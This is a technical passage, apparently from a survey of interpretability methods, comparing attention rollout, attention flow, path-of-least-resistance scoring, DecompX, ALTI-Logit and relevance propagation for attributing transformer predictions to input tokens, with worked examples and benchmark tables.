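Rollout adds up the weights of all paths from an input token to a final representation. Other methods use the same graph of paths, but measure how much could pass through it at once or find the single strongest path. The choice of method matters most in decoders, where an early token has far more paths to the final position than a late one. A score that adds up paths can therefore reflect a token's position more than its effect.

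### Attention flow as a network of pipes

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow alongside rollout. It treats the attention graph as a network of pipes, where each representation is a junction and the weight position $i$ gives to position $j$ in the layer below is the capacity of the pipe between them. A flow assigns each pipe an amount no greater than its capacity. The amount entering a junction must equal the amount leaving it, except at the input token and the final representation, where the flow starts and ends. An input token's score is the largest total flow from it to the final representation. As in rollout, the capacities are averaged over heads, with the residual connection counted as half.

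A path can therefore carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. This difference can reverse the ranking of input tokens. For example, an encoder might have two layers, no residual connections and the input tokens A, B and C at positions 1, 2 and 3, with the output coming from position 3.

| | A (position 1) | B (position 2) | C (position 3) |
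|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, weights at position 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, weights at position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, weights at position 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rollout score | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Attention flow score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Token A reaches the output only through position 1, along two successive connections with weights of 0.5. Rollout multiplies the weights and gives A a score of 0.25. Flow treats them as pipe capacities and gives A 0.5, because two pipes of capacity 0.5 in a row can carry 0.5. Token B scores 0.4 with both methods, so it ranks first under rollout and last under flow. The flow scores add up to 1.5 because each is computed separately, with the whole network's capacity available. The scores for A and C both use the full capacity of the pipe from position 1 to the output, though it could not carry both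 amounts at once.

If the heads only copied vectors and the attention weights were constants, A's real share of the output would be 0.25, the value rollout gives. A transformer has no mechanism that fills each connection to its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the maximum possibility of a token's identity reaching a higher layer, so it is best read as an upper limit. In their own tests, flow still matched each token's effect about as well as rollout or better.

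Attention flow is an upper limit on how much information the attention weights could let through, so it can be high even when little gets through. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, studied why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They computed the attention flow from the decoder back to the negation word in the source sentence, for translations between English and Chinese. Average flow ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and the rank correlation between flow and whether the model had translated the word was never above 0.15. In the fourth decoder layer, from English to Chinese, flow averaged 0.89 for translated negations and 0.91 for dropped ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the information did reach the decoder, which may be true, but the flow values show only that the attention weights allowed it to.

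Flow also takes a lot of computation. For a model with $d$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema report that rollout takes $O(dn^2)$ time and flow takes $O(d^2n^4)$. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by up to 16 for flow.

### The claim that attention flows are Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group $S$ of players would get on its own. The value of player $i$ is the amount that $i$ adds on joining, averaged over all $n!$ orders $R$ in which the players could join:

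$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_R^i \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_R^i\big)\Big]$$

where $P_R^i$ is the set of players who join before $i$. The values add up to the full payoff, players who always add the same amount get the same value, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. The rule also copes with redundancy. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing one changes nothing, yet each gets half of the credit.

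When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are the tokens, and the payoff for a group of tokens is some quality of the model's output when only that group is present. Computing the values exactly takes a number of runs that doubles with every added token, so a substitute that needs less computation would be valuable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow is such a substitute.

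They define a different game, whose players are the nodes of a single layer, such as the input tokens. A group's payoff is the flow that passes through its members. They compute the flow once, on the complete graph, rather than again for each group. Each player therefore adds the same amount, its own outflow, to every group it joins, so its average contribution over all orders is also that outflow. The proof works because the payoff is just a sum of the players' scores.

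Any list of numbers can be Shapley values if the payoff of a group is defined as the sum of its members' numbers. This includes rollout scores, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that they cannot be Shapley values. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, use this construction for decoders and call the result trivial.

They also object that the original proof assumes blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Tokens in one layer can share limited capacity further on, as A and C share a pipe in the table above. If we recompute the flow for each group of tokens, A adds 0.5 when it joins before C and nothing when it joins after. Its Shapley value in that game is 0.25, half of its attention flow.

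A maximum flow also need not be unique. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that the total is fixed, but there may be several ways to divide it among the tokens. In the same example, the three tokens can together send at most 1. B supplies 0.4 of it, but A may supply anything from 0 to 0.5, with C making up the rest. An algorithm returns one of these divisions more or less arbitrarily, so scores taken from a single joint flow are not well defined. Abnar and Zuidema avoid this problem because they compute a separate maximum flow for each token and use only its size as the score.

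None of these repairs would make the scores Shapley values of the model's prediction, because the payoff never involves running the model on fewer tokens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct. They say it reflects the model's confidence, but they do not measure this. They also suggest that if a token has zero flow in one layer but not in the layer below, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer. This does not follow from a game about flow, and it would rarely apply because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

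Metzger and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model, trained to classify the sentiment of tweets, on "John is a good killer". The model gave the negative label a probability of 0.89, which fell to 0.10 when they added a smiling emoji. Attention flow still gave "killer" the highest score of the ordinary tokens and the emoji a low one, even though adding the emoji had reversed the classification. Some individual heads attended to the emoji alone, but averaging over heads hid this.

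### Bringing in the prediction, and keeping only the important paths

Attention flow depends on the text but not on the answer being explained. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the capacities depend on the answer too. For each attention weight, they take the derivative of the answer's score, multiply it by the weight, set negative products to zero and average over heads. A pipe is then wide only if the weight is large and increasing it further would raise the score. They also add a logarithmic penalty that rises steeply as any pipe's flow approaches zero or its capacity. With this penalty there is exactly one best flow, which in the three-token example splits the shared pipe roughly equally between A and C.

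They tested the method on encoders that classify text, by masking the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction. AttCAT combines gradients and attention weights without computing a flow.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
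|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| Flow with gradient-weighted capacities | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Gradient-weighted flow did best of the methods tested on every dataset except Yelp. Its lead over AttCAT is small or absent except on IMDB, but its lead over plain attention flow is larger, so most of the improvement probably comes from the gradients. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that their scores are Shapley values, but the payoff is again a sum of outflows computed once.

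Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, drop attention weights altogether and follow gradients. By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. They call the contribution of a sequence of nodes $\pi = [\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots]$ its influence:

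$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{k} \frac{\partial \pi_k(z)}{\partial \pi_{k-1}(z)}\right]$$

The average runs over inputs $z$ on a straight line between a text of placeholders and the actual text, as in integrated gradients. The output is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, for example "is" minus "are". Influence can be negative, so this method, unlike rollout and flow, can show that a misleading noun works against the correct answer.

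BERT has too many paths to rank them all, so Lu and colleagues search greedily. They start with the input token and the output, add the first-layer representation that passes on the most influence, keep it, and move to the next layer. In a second pass, they determine whether each step uses a particular attention head or the residual connection. In tests on agreement, pronouns and sentiment, residual connections made up 75.4% of the steps, so the strongest path typically goes through a head in only about one layer in four. This fits Dong and colleagues' evidence that short paths matter most.

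The paths also suggested how BERT goes wrong. In sentences like "the farmer that the teachers love is tall", with a singular subject, the influence of "that" followed the same route as the subject's influence and ended in the same head of the last layer. With a plural subject, the influence of "that" went to the subject's position first, through another head. Lu and colleagues think that BERT treats "that" as a singular pronoun whenever this gives the right number. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on a few diagrams. The greedy search is also a weakness, because it can discard the start of a strong path if other paths with the same start cancel it.

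Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, keep more than one path. For each prediction, they extract the part of the graph made up of its most important edges, which gives a diagram that a person can read. But pruning can remove paths that together carry much of the total weight. In the "key to cabinets" example from the previous section, three paths connect "key" to the final representation, with weights of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.06. Dropping every edge below 0.2 leaves only the path through "to". A reader of the diagram would conclude that "key" acts through "to", although that path carries 0.09 of a total of 0.25. A deep model has many more weak paths, and how much they matter together is an open question.

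### Why causal masking favours early tokens

In a decoder, information can only stay at its position or move to a later one. A path from position $s$ to the final position $t$ therefore visits positions in non-decreasing order, and with $L$ layers the number of such paths is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

For "key to cabinets" with two layers, this gives three paths from "key", two from "to" and one from "cabinets". For a model with 28 layers, *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) counts 28 paths from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. It takes the formula from *Transformers Need Glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which noted that the causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the final token.

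Adding layers to the three-token example without changing the weights shows the effect on rollout. The table also includes attention flow, and all scores are for the final representation at "cabinets".

| Layers | Rollout: key | to | cabinets | Flow: key | to | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
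| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With two layers, "key" has the lowest rollout score, and with ten it has 93% of the total. The random walk from the previous section explains why. As the walk goes down through the layers, it can stay where it is or move to an earlier position, but it can't move forward, so it stays at the first token once it gets there. Given enough layers, it nearly always ends there, whatever the tokens are.

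From four layers on, attention flow settles into a different pattern, in which each token's score is the sum of the last layer's weights at "cabinets" from that token's position onwards. The weights are 0.1 for "key", 0.3 for "to" and 0.6 for "cabinets", so the scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. Jin and colleagues show that such a sum is always an upper limit, because everything from position $s$ must enter the final junction through the pipes from position $s$ or later. In a deep network, the lower layers often have enough capacity for the score to reach this limit. An earlier token then always scores higher than a later one, because every weight is positive. The weights of the other layers no longer affect the scores, so a few additions give the same result as the computationally intensive flow algorithm.

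Wu, Wang and colleagues proved the general result for rollout in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025). In a decoder made only of attention, and under certain limits on the size of its matrices, the first token's share tends to 1 as the number of layers grows. A residual connection does not by itself prevent this. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, write each layer as

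$$R^{l} = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A^{l}$$

where $\lambda_l$ is the weight of the attention branch, and show that the outcome depends on the sum of the $\lambda_l$ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit, as it does when every $\lambda_l$ is one half, the first token still takes everything. If it stays finite, later tokens keep some share. Real models have a finite number of layers, so what counts for them is how large the sum is. In the ten-layer example, lowering $\lambda_l$ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the share of "key" from 0.93 to 0.51.

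Trained weights add to the structural bias. Decoders put much of their attention on a few unimportant tokens, often the very first, called attention sinks. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, attribute sinks to the softmax, which forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to collect, as with BERT's separator token. If sinks in decoders also have short vectors, rollout will greatly overstate their influence, because it uses only attention weights. If each position gives half of its attention to the first token and the residual connection counts as half, a quarter of the remaining share moves to that token in every layer, and after 28 layers less than 0.04% is left for all the other tokens.

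Liang and colleagues found that rollout maps of different texts look much alike for this reason. They split the rollout product by the number of layers in which a path goes through attention rather than the residual connection. That number averages 14 in the usual rollout of a 28-layer model. The parts with only one or two attention steps had weaker sinks and differed more between texts. They also trained an image classifier on maps from several models to recognise which text had produced a map, then tested it on a model left out of the training data. When that model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the text from 27.9% of the rollout maps and from 76.5% of the maps for three attention steps. A map can be distinctive enough to identify its text without showing what the model relied on, but a map that isn't can hardly explain a particular prediction.

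### Correcting flow for position

Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for position in decoders. Metzger and colleagues applied this advice to flow by requiring that every token score $c$, regardless of its position, if every pipe has the same capacity $c$. They divide each flow by a correction meant to achieve this. As printed, however, their divisor simplifies to a number that does not depend on the source token's position, so it could not change the ranking. Jin and colleagues' analysis implies that the right divisor is $t-s+1$, because that many separate paths can carry flow at once.

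Even the right divisor may not help much. In the ten-layer example, it changes the flow scores from 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.60, which replaces the bias towards early tokens with a bias towards late ones. The same would tend to happen in any decoder deep enough for flow to reach its limit, because the corrected score is then the average of the last layer's weights from position $s$ onwards, and the residual connection gives the last position at least half of the total weight. Metzger and colleagues reported that the first token dominated in GPT-2 and in a related dialogue model, whatever the input, but they also saw the scores respond to content. When GPT-2 predicted "doctor" while continuing "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession".

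### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues respond with RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which scores a token by its single best path instead of adding up paths. RIFT treats the attention graph as an electrical circuit. The conductance of an edge is the adjusted attention weight $c_l(i,j)$, with the residual connection counted as half, so the edge's resistance is $1/c_l(i,j)$. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its edges. A token's score is one divided by the smallest resistance of any path from the token to the final position.

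A standard shortest-path calculation finds the best path for all tokens at once. Let $B_l(j)$ be the smallest resistance from position $j$ after layer $l$ to the final position. One starts at the top, with $B_L(t) = 0$ and $B_L(i) = \infty$ for all other positions, and works downwards:

$$B_{l-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_l(i,j)} + B_l(i)\right]$$

The score of token $s$ is $1/B_0(s)$. Computing the scores takes $O(LT^2)$ time for $T$ tokens, about the same as rollout. Recording which $i$ gave each minimum lets us recover the path too.

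In "key to cabinets" with two layers, the three paths from "key" have resistances of 1 + 10 = 11, 3.3 + 3.3 = 6.7 and 10 + 1.7 = 11.7. The path through "to" has the lowest resistance, so "key" scores 1/6.7 = 0.15, while "to" scores 0.21 and "cabinets" 0.30. With ten layers, the scores for "key", "to" and "cabinets" are 0.068, 0.062 and 0.060. "Key" now ranks first, as it does with rollout, because the first position can attend only to itself and staying there adds little resistance. But its lead is tiny compared with 0.93 against 0.07 for rollout. A link with a conductance of 0.01 adds 100 to a path's resistance, so the score is sensitive to the weakest link on the best path.

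To separate the effect of structure from that of content, Jin and colleagues calculate each score as if all edges had the same conductance $c$. Every path then has $L$ edges and a resistance of $L/c$, so the best-path score is $c/L$ for every token. Attention flow is $c(t-s+1)$, which grows in proportion to the distance from the end, and rollout is $c^L N(s,t)$, which grows roughly like the distance to the power $L-1$. They also consider effective resistance, the resistance of the whole circuit when current may spread over all paths. Its inverse lies between $c(t-s+1)/L$ and $c(t-s+1)$. Real attention weights are never all equal, because each position's weights must sum to one, but the calculation shows that rollout and flow favour early tokens even when the weights hold no information, while the best-path score does not. Experiments are needed to test whether the best-path score reflects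 a token's influence.

### Testing scores by replacing tokens

Jin and colleagues used three Qwen3 decoders with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and one Llama 3.2 decoder with 3 billion. In most prompts, the model had to look something up, such as the letter paired with "river" in records like "river: M" placed among filler sentences. Harder versions required two steps, or required the model to give the first of two conflicting values. In another 128 prompts, the model had to answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph with one word from the text.

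They replaced each of 12 tokens in each prompt with another of the same kind, such as a different letter or key word, and measured how much the score of the right answer changed relative to a wrong one. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability instead. They tried two random replacements per token and averaged the sizes of the changes. The effects of the two replacements had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, so no method could be expected to match the measured effects perfectly.

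Their first hypothesis, that effective resistance would predict these effects, failed. An exploratory round of 192 prompts for each of two models suggested that the path of least resistance might predict them instead. In the next table, a negative correlation with position means that a score tends to be higher for earlier tokens. The first number in each cell is for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the second is for the version trained to follow instructions.

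| Score | Rank correlation with position | Rank correlation with replacement effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.73 / −0.60 | 0.02 / 0.28 |
| Attention flow | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.13 / 0.00 |
| Effective resistance | −0.96 / −0.91 | −0.14 / −0.01 |
| Widest path (weakest edge only) | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| Path of least resistance | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

They then fixed the code and the criterion for success and ran nine new sets of 64 prompts. The correlation between the path of least resistance and the replacement effects averaged 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the set, which was 0.23 to 0.50 higher than for rollout and 0.44 to 0.65 higher than for attention flow. In 383 of the 384 new Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, as expected from the running sums in the example. The tendency was weaker in Llama, with correlations of −0.67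 to −0.55 with position. Rollout's bias towards early tokens emerged with depth. In the smaller Qwen3 models, its correlation with position fell from 0.59 when Jin and colleagues cut the graph after two layers to −0.66 with all 28 layers.

These margins are trustworthy because the test was fixed in advance, but the task favors a single path, since the answer is one token that the model has to find and copy. For that token, the best path was a single jump in 94% to 100% of prompts. It stayed at the token's own position, moved to the final position in one layer, and stayed there. The method therefore mostly reports the strongest attention weight from the final position to the token in any layer. Using that weight alone scored 0.03 to 0.20 lower, and came very close in two of the sets. A single best path might do much worse on a film review, where many words push the verdict in both directions,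 but nobody has tested this.

Much of the success also comes from distinguishing relevant records from irrelevant ones. On the lookup prompts, a score that only marked the tokens of the relevant records would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the path of least resistance. Among the remaining tokens, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33, though effects there were small and the two replacements agreed at only 0.29 to 0.43. On the Wikipedia questions, the path reached 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for a score that marked the answer and the words in its sentence that also appeared in the question.

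In these tests, how the scores combined edges mattered more than how they measured them. Much of the work on layer scores has gone into improving on attention weights, but using these alternatives as edges did not give better paths. Edges based on the length of value vectors gave 0.51 to 0.62 on the lookup prompts, about the same as plain weights, and were slightly worse on Wikipedia text (0.57 and 0.65). Edges based on each layer's Jacobian gave 0.51 and 0.60 in the two sets where Jin and colleagues tried them. Multiplying the weights along the best path, as rollout does along every path, was worse than adding resistances in seven of the nine sets.

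The method's practical advantage is speed. It scored all tokens of a prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. On the Wikipedia prompts, attention flow took about 73 seconds, and replacing every token in turn took 4.4 or 11.4 seconds on a graphics card, depending on the model. But the method needs the attention weights of every layer, which commonly used fast attention code does not return. The evidence comes from small models, prompts of at most 307 tokens, one-token answers, and 12 scored tokens per prompt, chosen so that relevant words were over-represented.

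### Influence by position and influence by token

Herasimchyk and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite verdict on rollout. They found that it closely matches measured influence in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, provided that one measures the weight of the residual connection and does not assume it. For each layer, they compute

$$\lambda_l = \frac{\|X^{l}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}^{l}\| - \|X^{l-1}\|}{2\,\|X^{l}\|}$$

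where $X^{l-1}$ is the layer's input, $\mathrm{Attn}^l$ is what attention adds and $X^l$ is their sum. This is a true Shapley value for a game with two players, the residual connection and the attention branch, in which the payoff is the length of the sum. If the input has length 4 and attention adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, $\lambda_l$ is 0.2. If the added vector points the opposite way, $\lambda_l$ is 0.

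Measured influence is the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input vector, averaged at each position over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. Its profile is typically U-shaped, highest at the beginning and end of the text. The Wasserstein distance between this profile and the one computed by rollout is the average distance one must move the scores to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, it was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections, 0.60 when they were given the usual weight of one half, and 0.09 with measured weights. Measuring influence by blanking out tokens instead of using gradients gave similar distances (0.64, 0.63 and 0.10).

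Their theory attributes the U shape to opposing tendencies. Causal masking moves influence towards the start, while strong residual connections and position codes that favour nearby tokens keep it near the end. To test this, they multiplied the output of every attention branch by 0.8 or 1.2 in six of the models. The rollout correctly predicted whether the shares of the first and last tenth of the text would rise or fall in all 24 cases. The U shape may be related to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of facts in the middle of a long text, but that effect concerns how often a model answers correctly, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to future work.

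The two studies measure different things, so a method can describe the average effect of position very well and still rank the tokens of a single prompt badly. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts, which removes the content and leaves the typical influence of each position. For half of the models, they also removed content from the attention weights, so that the weights depended only on distance. Such a rollout gives nearly the same scores for every text of the same length, so it cannot show whether "key" or "cabinets" determined a verb's form. Jin and colleagues tested which of 12 tokens in a single prompt mattered. Position hardly helps to predict this in their prompts, where distance from the end correlated with the replacement effects at between −0.19 and 0.12.

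The results may also depend on how influence is measured. When Jin and colleagues compared the scores with gradients instead of replacements, the path of least resistance still did best in most of the lookup sets, but rollout matched or beat it in two. They also tested only the usual rollout, which counts the residual connection as half, and Herasimchyk and colleagues found that this version is far from measured influence. Rollout with measured residual weights might therefore do better on the replacement test, at least because it would favor early tokens less. It would still add up every path, and neither group has tried it on individual prompts.

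## Following contributions through to a particular prediction

Rollout and attention flow trace contributions only as far as the final representation, so they give the same scores whichever prediction is being explained. These scores are also never negative. For "The key to the cabinets", neither method can show whether "cabinets" made "is" more or less likely.

Both problems disappear if one can write the final representation $x$ as a sum of vectors $x_{\leftarrow k}$, one for each input token $k$. The output layer gives every word $w$ a score, called its logit, by taking the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector $u_w$. The logit then splits in the same way:

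$$\text{logit}_w = x \cdot u_w = \sum_k x_{\leftarrow k}\cdot u_w$$

Suppose that the first entry of each vector stands for grammatical number, with positive values for the singular, and the second for topic. The part from "key" is (2, 1) and the part from "cabinets" is (−1, 3). To explain why the model preferred "is" to "are", we take the dot product of each part with the difference between the two words' vectors, say (1, 0). "Key" then contributes 2 and "cabinets" contributes −1. Measuring contributions by vector length would give "cabinets" a 59% share, even though it worked against the answer. For two words that differ only in topic, with a difference of (0, 1), "key" would contribute 1 and "cabinets" 3. Each token's part is hard to find after a dozen or more layers.

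### Carrying vectors instead of scores

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep a separate vector $x_{i\leftarrow k}^l$ for every position $i$, layer $l$ and input token $k$. At the start, each position holds only its own token. In every later layer, the parts pass through the same heads as the whole vector:

$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^{h}\; x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

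The residual connection adds the old parts to these new ones. For normalization, DecompX uses the single-layer method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. DecompX then passes the parts on as vectors, so the next layer's matrices can act on their directions, whereas rollout would reduce each part to a number. After the last layer, the parts also go through the classifier, which gives one number per token and class. For each class, these numbers add up to the model's score.

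The example in which rollout failed shows the benefit. In layer 1, "to" and "cabinets" both copy the vector of "key". In layer 2, "cabinets" copies the vector at "to" with its sign reversed, so the two paths from "key" to "cabinets" cancel.

| | Part from "key" | Part from "cabinets" | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" after layer 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "cabinets" after layer 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
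| Added to "cabinets" in layer 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| "cabinets" after layer 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The part from "key" correctly ends at zero, whereas rollout gave "key" 50%. DecompX also drops rollout's assumption of fixed proportions, because a head that reads only grammatical number moves only the parts that contain it. However, it needs more memory, since a 500-token text requires 250,000 vectors per layer instead of 500.

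The sums are exact only because DecompX treats several quantities as constants: the attention weights, the standard deviations and, for each hidden unit in a feed-forward block, the ratio $g(u)/u$ of its output to its input. This ratio is the factor that Kobayashi and colleagues derived from integrated gradients, so a token whose effect comes from switching a unit off still gets no credit for it.

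Freezing the other ratios can also mislead. Suppose a vector (4, −4) consists of (3, −3) from one token and (1, −1) from another. Normalization turns it into (1, −1), and the second token gets a quarter of the credit, even though removing it would leave the normalized vector unchanged. BERT's classifier also contains the function tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. If a unit there receives 10 from one token and −9.9 from another, its input is 0.1 and its output is just under 0.1. The two tokens get scores of about 9.97 and −9.87, far outside that range. The scores add up to the unit's output, but neither is close to how much the output would change if that token were removed.

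The constant vectors in each layer don't belong to any token. Modarressi and colleagues divide each one among the tokens, giving each token a share proportional to the absolute value of the dot product between the constant vector and that token's part of the representation. They chose this rule rather than deriving it, but it barely affected the ranking of tokens in their tests. Its main use is to make the contributions add up to the correct total, so that zero separates tokens that support the prediction from tokens that oppose it.

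Modarressi and colleagues tested the scores on BERT classifiers by masking the highest-scoring tokens. On film reviews, accuracy averaged over different amounts of masking fell to 40.8% with DecompX, compared with 57.7% for ALTI, 64.5% for integrated gradients and 67.1% for GlobEnc, where lower is better. Some of DecompX's lead comes from its scores having signs, since a method without signs may mask words that opposed the prediction and so make the model more confident. Leaving out the classifier worsened the results more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks. Carrying vectors between layers still beat GlobEnc when the classifier, the feed-forward blocks and the constants were all left out, which supports the view that reducing vectors to numbers between layers loses information that matters.

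### Splitting a logit by layer

A cheaper approach uses the fact that the final representation is a running total. Every layer adds the output of its attention block and of its feed-forward block to what the position already holds, so each addition has its own effect on the logit. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, split the attention block's addition further, by the position $j$ it came from. Call the resulting change in the logit $\Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}$. The representation at $j$ is already a mixture, so they divide this change among the input tokens using the rollout of ALTI scores up to the layer below, $M^{l-1}$:

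$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s} = \sum_l \sum_j \Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}\, M^{l-1}_{js}$$

They call this method ALTI-Logit. In their example, two representations add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time" as the next word after "Once upon a". If "upon" makes up half of the first representation and a quarter of the second, "upon" scores 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

ALTI-Logit gets the cancelling example right, because the two opposite vectors arrive at the final position in separate layers and their logit changes are 1 and −1. It can still fail when it traces logit changes back through earlier layers. Suppose the vector at "to" after layer 1 is (1, 3), the sum of (1, 0) from "key" and (0, 3) from "to" itself, and a layer 2 head copies only the first entry to the final position. All of the resulting change in the verb's logit comes from "key". ALTI gives "key" 25% of the vector at "to", so ALTI-Logit gives it 25%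 of the change, while DecompX would give it 100%.

The token scores also add up to only the part of the logit that comes directly from the attention blocks, excluding constants. They leave out what the feed-forward blocks add, which can matter. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found one hidden unit in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", and another that favours plural nouns after "these" or "those".

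The evaluation tests whether the highest scores fall on the word that grammatically determines the answer. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by that word's rank), so a perfect score is 1. The "no mixing" column assumes that each position still represents its own token. The results are for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

| Deciding word | Average distance in tokens | No mixing | ALTI-Logit | Deleting each token | Random |
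|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner directly before a noun | 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Determiner, then adjective and noun | 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Subject of a distant verb | 16.4 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Name to be repeated | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Tracing the mixing helps when the deciding word is far away but hurts when it is near. The harm makes sense when a determiner comes directly before the noun, because the model predicts the noun from the determiner's position and the simpler method credits that position with all the information it holds. Like the agreement test of Value Zeroing, these results show that the scores are plausible but not that they are faithful.

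### Passing relevance backwards

In relevance propagation, which works back from the answer's score to the input, each step divides the relevance $R_j$ of an output among the inputs that produced it. For a linear step $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$, the usual rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

with a tiny number added to $z_j$ to avoid division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. An activation function with one input and one output simply passes its relevance on. If one also freezes the attention weights and standard deviations, these rules give each token the same score as DecompX, apart from the treatment of constants. The two methods apply the same linear map in opposite directions. DecompX finds the parts of every representation on the way forward, while relevance propagation explains one chosen answer in a single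 backward pass and needs far less memory.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined relevance with rollout. Conservation alone does not keep the scores reasonable. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. They therefore rescale the relevance of the two branches so that neither total can exceed what came in. For each layer, they then take the relevance $R$ of the attention weights for the chosen class and multiply it by the gradient $\nabla A$ of that class's score:

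$$\bar A = I + \text{mean over heads of } \big(\nabla A \odot R\big)^+$$

The plus sign means that negative products are set to zero. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the final scores. These depend on the class, but they are never negative, and they do not add up to the class's score because the conserved relevance is only one of the quantities used to compute them.

Chefer and colleagues erased pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the model's average accuracy. It fell to 17.0% with their method and 20.1% with rollout. Using only the layer nearest the output gave 18.0%, so most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance, and only about one point from multiplying the layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that the product of gradients and relevance approximates a squared relevance. Squaring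 makes a negative contribution look positive, so removing the negative products does not reliably remove opposing evidence. A later version by Chefer's group dropped the relevance and multiplied the attention weights by their gradients. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) lists several newer methods that also add gradients.

AttnLRP itself goes back to passing relevance all the way to the input, and does not freeze attention. Its new rules concern two steps. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and the product is zero if either factor is zero, so AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. This is also the Shapley value of a product of two numbers when the baseline is zero. The weights then pass their half back through the softmax. If $s_i$ is the weight that results from the attention score $e_i$, the rule is

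$$R_{e_i} = e_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

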